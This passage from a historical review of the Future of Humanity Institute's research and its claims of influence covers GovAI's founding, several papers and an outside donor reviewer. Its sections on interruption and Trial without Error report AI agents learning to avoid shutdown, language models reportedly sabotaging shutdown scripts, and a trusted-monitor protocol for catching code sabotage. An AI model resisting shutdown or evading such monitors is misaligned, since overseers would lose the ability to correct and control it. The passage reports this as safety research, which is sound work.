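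The claim about the government looks weaker. UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page dates the official response to 16 January 2017, nine days before FHI published its review. Tech Monitor reported that the Turing Institute had already offered to take a leading role, so a commission was not far-fetched, but nothing found so far confirms that the government agreed to one.

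Three days after the response, the British Academy (2017) published a reaction from the two chairs of its data governance project with the Royal Society. They welcomed a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise but did not mention a commission, which would be an odd omission if the government had just promised one.

In its budget later that year, the government did announce a new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) and the British Academy's *The importance of governance in today's data driven world* both attribute this partly to a recommendation from the Royal Society and British Academy project, though the academy was not a neutral judge of its own influence. FHI may have added to the general pressure for such a body, but its evidence was one contribution among several, and its account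 of the government's decision was at best premature.

### GovAI under its own name

The team began to present itself separately from FHI around the time of the launch. Dafoe's slides from December 2017, for a workshop at a machine-learning conference in California, already show the web address governance.ai. In them, he defined the AI governance problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" to ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially.

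Dafoe divided the research into three parts. The technical landscape covers what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and how much it takes to make them safe. AI politics covers the interests and conflicts of governments, companies and the public. AI governance covers the institutions that might manage the technology and these conflicts, and the values those institutions should serve. He suggested learning from earlier cases, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In the autumn he had been writing an unpublished "AI Strategy research agenda". The agenda he published in 2018, presumably the same project, was called *AI Governance*.

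FHI's quarterly series apparently stopped with the issue that announced the programme, but GovAI published its own annual report for 2018. The programme had five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates and two recent hires, Leung and Markus Anderljung, who together filled one and a half project management posts. It had renamed itself the "Center for the Governance of AI", partly to signal its growth. Dafoe, one of two co-directors at the launch, signed the report as director.

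GovAI counted more than ten research outputs for the year and described ten. These include Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI plans, a paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more, and a reading list on AI and international security. At least three of the ten began before the programme existed, including the survey of AI researchers that FHI had reported in mid-2017 and the malicious use report. GovAI described the malicious use report as "largely prepared by GovAI/FHI", although Avin was its second author and Cambridge researchers had helped organise the workshop.

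The third is the paper *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), which identifies what would be distinctive about governing superintelligent AI and works out which considerations should get extra weight as a result. FHI had announced the first version in its review of 2016. The ten outputs therefore fairly represent the group's work up to the end of 2018, but not its work in that year alone.

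GovAI's list of grants included $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund for a project it had worked on with Zhang. It also included Open Philanthropy's £13.3m award, which was for FHI as a whole. GovAI did not say how much of that it would get.

GovAI wrote that it had "large ambitions and demands for growth" and relied on FHI's operations staff to help it hire. From 2020, Oxford's hiring freeze made recruitment much harder. GovAI became independent of the university in 2021. The freeze would have been a good reason to leave, although GovAI's actual reasons are not documented here.

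## Research and influence, checked against other sources

FHI's updates rarely gave a paper more than a few lines and usually left out the methods. Four of the papers FHI promoted in 2016 and 2017 cover much of the range of its research. Two are about keeping machine-learning systems under human control, one is a survey of AI researchers, and one offers a reason why nobody has seen aliens.

### Interrupting a machine that learns

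*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their example is a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, someone shuts the robot down and takes it indoors, which reduces the reward it gets for working outside. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, though nobody intended that.

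Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of its task. Let π be the robot's own rule for choosing actions and σ the behaviour that the overseer imposes. After a history h, the robot takes action a with probability

θI(h)σ(a|h) + (1 − θI(h))π(a|h)

Here I(h) measures how strongly the overseer calls for an interruption, and θ is the chance that the call takes effect. This chance starts below 1 and rises slowly, so the robot gets enough uninterrupted experience. The robot is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

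Some standard methods already pass this test. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the best available action will follow, even if an interruption prevents it. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change to Sarsa.

The result covers only what a system learns from past interruptions. A more capable system could still foresee a shutdown and try to prevent it. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

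### Learning without a single mistake

*Trial without Error* (2017) deals with accidents during training. William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans had a person watch a program as it learned to play Atari games. The person blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as shooting its own defences in Space Invaders. The program then received a penalty, and a safe action replaced the blocked one. After about four hours, a second program trained on the person's decisions took over from the person.

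This prevented every catastrophe when catastrophes were easy to recognise. In Road Runner, where the aim was to stop the character dying on the first level, it reduced deaths but did not eliminate them, because the learning program found situations that the blocker misjudged.

"Trial without Error" also concluded that its method would not scale. The rarer a catastrophe is, the more harmless actions a person has to watch before seeing enough examples to train the blocker. In a more complex environment, this would take an impractical amount of labour. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested a related division of labour, in which a weaker but trusted language model screened a stronger model's code and people checked the most suspicious parts. This approach caught most of the deliberate sabotage.

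FHI linked to the paper and its videos in the autumn issue but did not mention the negative finding. Readers would have had to open the paper to learn that one of the institute's main safety results of the year was a partial but useful failure.

### When AI researchers expected human-level AI

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues, including Evans and Allan Dafoe, contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. They mainly asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

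Grace and colleagues got the 45-year figure by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves, which hides a lot of disagreement. Respondents from Asia expected the milestone in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74.

The wording made an even bigger difference. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, respondents gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Since occupations are made up of tasks, it's hard to see how both forecasts could be right. The Future of Humanity Institute rightly warned readers that such estimates are subjective and might not be accurate, but it gave only the 45-year figure.

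Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, who put a 50% chance on machines doing every task by 2047, compared with an earlier estimate of about 2061. For every occupation, the date was 2116. The survey is now three years old, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think after the progress since then.

### Sleeping aliens

Anders Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after dormancy in hot weather, as an answer to the Fermi paradox. They suggested that advanced civilisations may already exist but be waiting for the universe to cool.

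The argument starts from the physical law that erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Empty space is now at about 3 kelvin and should cool towards roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin as the universe expands. The same store of energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures, so a patient civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would gather resources and go dormant.

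The hypothesis explains the silence only if nearly all advanced civilisations share this goal. They would also have a reason to keep their future supplies from being used up, for instance by stars burning fuel now, and astronomers might notice their efforts. Sandberg and colleagues devote much of the paper to what aliens would have to want for the hypothesis to hold.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published a more basic objection in 2019. Instead of releasing waste heat into empty space, a computer can transfer the disorder from erased bits to matter that is far from equilibrium, which the universe still has plenty of. The amount of this matter needed per bit does not depend on the temperature of space, so civilisations would gain nothing by waiting. Hanson was an FHI research associate, so both the idea and a strong rebuttal came from people connected to the institute.

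FHI had also told readers in mid-2017 that a forthcoming paper might remove the paradox. In that paper, released in 2018, Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord accounted for the uncertainty about each step towards intelligent life instead of multiplying best guesses. They found a 39% to 85% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe, in which case the lack of any sign of other civilisations needs no special explanation.

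### The Finnish president's speech

FHI's main claim of influence on a foreign government concerns Finland. In February 2016, twenty academics and policymakers from five countries, including Finland, met in Oxford to discuss the governance of existential risk. According to FHI, researchers from the institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism then went to Helsinki, where they met with several government agencies and attended meetings at the president's office.

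*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, by Sebastian Farquhar and five co-authors, followed in early 2017. Working on behalf of the Finnish government, they considered more than a hundred measures and selected three that seemed easily accessible. The Future of Humanity Institute summarised these as more international planning for extreme pandemics, better governance of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), and institutions for future generations. By mid-2017, three working groups were drafting a white paper on pandemics, geoengineering and awareness of existential risk.

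In the autumn, the Future of Humanity Institute listed a speech by President Sauli Niinistö first among its outputs. It wrote that he had told the UN General Assembly about the importance of international efforts to reduce biorisks, "following FHI's advice on the subject area". "Following" could mean that he spoke because of the advice or only that he spoke after it.

The advice may well have reached Niinistö, since FHI's researchers had been to his office and the 2017 report recommended international work on pandemics. But Finland was interested in the subject before FHI got involved. In 2015 it chaired the steering group of the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to prevent and contain outbreaks, so Niinistö could have raised biological threats without FHI's advice.

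Comparing the report with the speech can show whether they discuss the same subject, but not who put it in the speech. Establishing that would require a dated briefing whose points the speaker used, or an acknowledgement from his office. FHI linked to the speech but did not identify the relevant passage, who had given the advice, or when. None of the seventeen researcher entries in that issue mentions Finland, and Farquhar, who had been working with the Finnish government, had left for a doctorate. The white paper does not appear in the autumn or winter issue either. FHI clearly had access to the Finnish government, but its claim to have influenced the speech, though plausible, rests on its own account.

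### Biosecurity

FHI's work on pathogens relied heavily on Piers Millett, a former acting head of the UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. He also advised the World Health Organization. In early 2017 he briefed its staff on which pathogens to prioritise for research, and he helped oversee a bank of samples from the Ebola epidemic. That December, four FHI researchers attended the convention's annual meeting in Geneva, where the institute held a side event on global catastrophic biological risks.

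In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of preventing the worst biological disasters. Human extinction from an engineered pathogen may be very unlikely, but it would prevent all future generations from existing. They concluded that reducing this risk could be more cost-effective than reducing smaller risks, even on conservative assumptions. The estimates are rough because there are no past human extinctions to base them on, and the conclusion depends on how much weight one gives to future people.

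In another FHI paper, Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed a policy for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. They suggested using liability insurance to make the price of an experiment reflect its danger to the public. They released a working paper in March 2016 and published it in the journal *Health Security* the following year. Both versions appear in the updates.

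### What FHI counted

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) mostly reported papers, talks, meetings and press coverage. Using Google News, it counted about 2,500 media mentions for 2016. The total included President Obama's comments on the work of FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, in a *Wired* interview, so it partly measures Bostrom's fame. Google News also lists many copies of the same story.

The Future of Humanity Institute reported that over 100 media articles had mentioned *Safely Interruptible Agents* and that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had pinned tweets about it. Hassabis and Legg co-founded DeepMind, where Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote the paper, worked, so they were promoting their own company's research. The institute also announced that its survey of AI researchers came 16th in Altmetric's list of the most discussed academic papers of 2017. Altmetric tracks attention in the news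 and online, which a paper can also attract by being alarming or wrong.

Some claims are too vague to check. In its review of 2016, FHI wrote that it had presented "top funding ideas" to a foundation, some major donors and a government agency, and that some had "already been adopted". It did not name the ideas or the funders. In 2017 it twice reported that Bostrom was advising "key actors" in AI, without naming them.

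FHI gave a total budget for 2017 but no cost for any project, so donors could not compare the survey with, for example, a year of Millett's travel and briefings. Nor did it discuss what would have happened without FHI, such as whether DeepMind would have studied interruptions anyway or whether another adviser would have reached Niinistö. These questions are hard for any research institute to answer, but they matter a lot to someone choosing where to give money.

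The updates still have a real advantage over later histories. They are dated, they name people, and they describe work before anyone knew how it would turn out. This makes it possible to follow up:

- A November 2016 workshop was meant to produce a paper on 15 to 20 important developments in biological engineering. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues published one on 20 emerging issues a year later, though FHI left it out of the winter issue.
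- Millett was taking the "first steps" on information hazards in biotechnology in autumn 2017. A paper on the subject, with Gregory Lewis as first author, came out in 2018.
- Drexler was writing about AI as a collection of services in mid-2017. He published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a very long report on the idea, in 2019.
- Ord's study of the atomic bomb was "forthcoming" in a magazine at the end of 2016. It came out in 2022, through GovAI.

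An institute looking back would probably mention the finished papers and forget the delays.

### An outside reviewer

The closest thing to an independent check came from a pseudonymous forum author who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors every December from 2016 to 2019 and tried to compare their output with their budgets. Because it is difficult to tell who deserves credit for outreach, the reviews concentrate on papers and omit most of the talks and meetings that fill FHI's updates.

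FHI spent £1.1m in 2016, according to the first review, a figure missing from FHI's own account of the year. The reviewer counted the work on interruptions among the year's most valuable research and thought FHI's output more likely to be useful than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a more mathematical group in Berkeley. But MIRI's work seemed less likely than FHI's to be done by someone else, and the reviewer advised giving to both, with somewhat more to MIRI.

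In 2017 FHI asked the reviewer to leave it out of the review. The reviewer complied but regretted doing so, because FHI had an impressive list of publications and would have been a strong candidate for donations. The review does not give FHI's reason for the request, which came in a year when FHI was inviting donations in its updates. The review also includes a short note praising *Trial without Error* for its negative finding.

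The same review lists the survey of AI researchers as the main achievement of AI Impacts, Grace's research group, which had a budget of around $60,000. FHI called the survey "the FHI paper". Both had a fair claim to credit, since Grace was an FHI associate and Evans worked there, but a donor who read both accounts could easily count the survey twice.

The reviews for 2018 and 2019 again covered FHI. The reviewer rated its research highly overall, with exceptions such as Bostrom's paper on technologies that could destroy civilisation by default, which seemed to add little that was new. In both years FHI did not answer emails about donations, and the reviewer thought it lacked talented people more than money. In the 2018 review, the reviewer also noted that FHI had to raise the money for a researcher's whole contract in advance, which made each researcher more expensive to support.

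The reviewer had friends at FHI and had once applied for a job there, and FHI saw drafts of its entries in 2016 and 2018. No public reply from FHI staff to the reviewer's assessment has turned up. In a comment on the 2017 review, someone from FHI corrected the employers of two AI researchers but did not mention the request to be left out. By contrast, the head of FHI's Cambridge counterpart answered the 2018 review with a list of missing publications and an explanation of why its output had been slow to appear.
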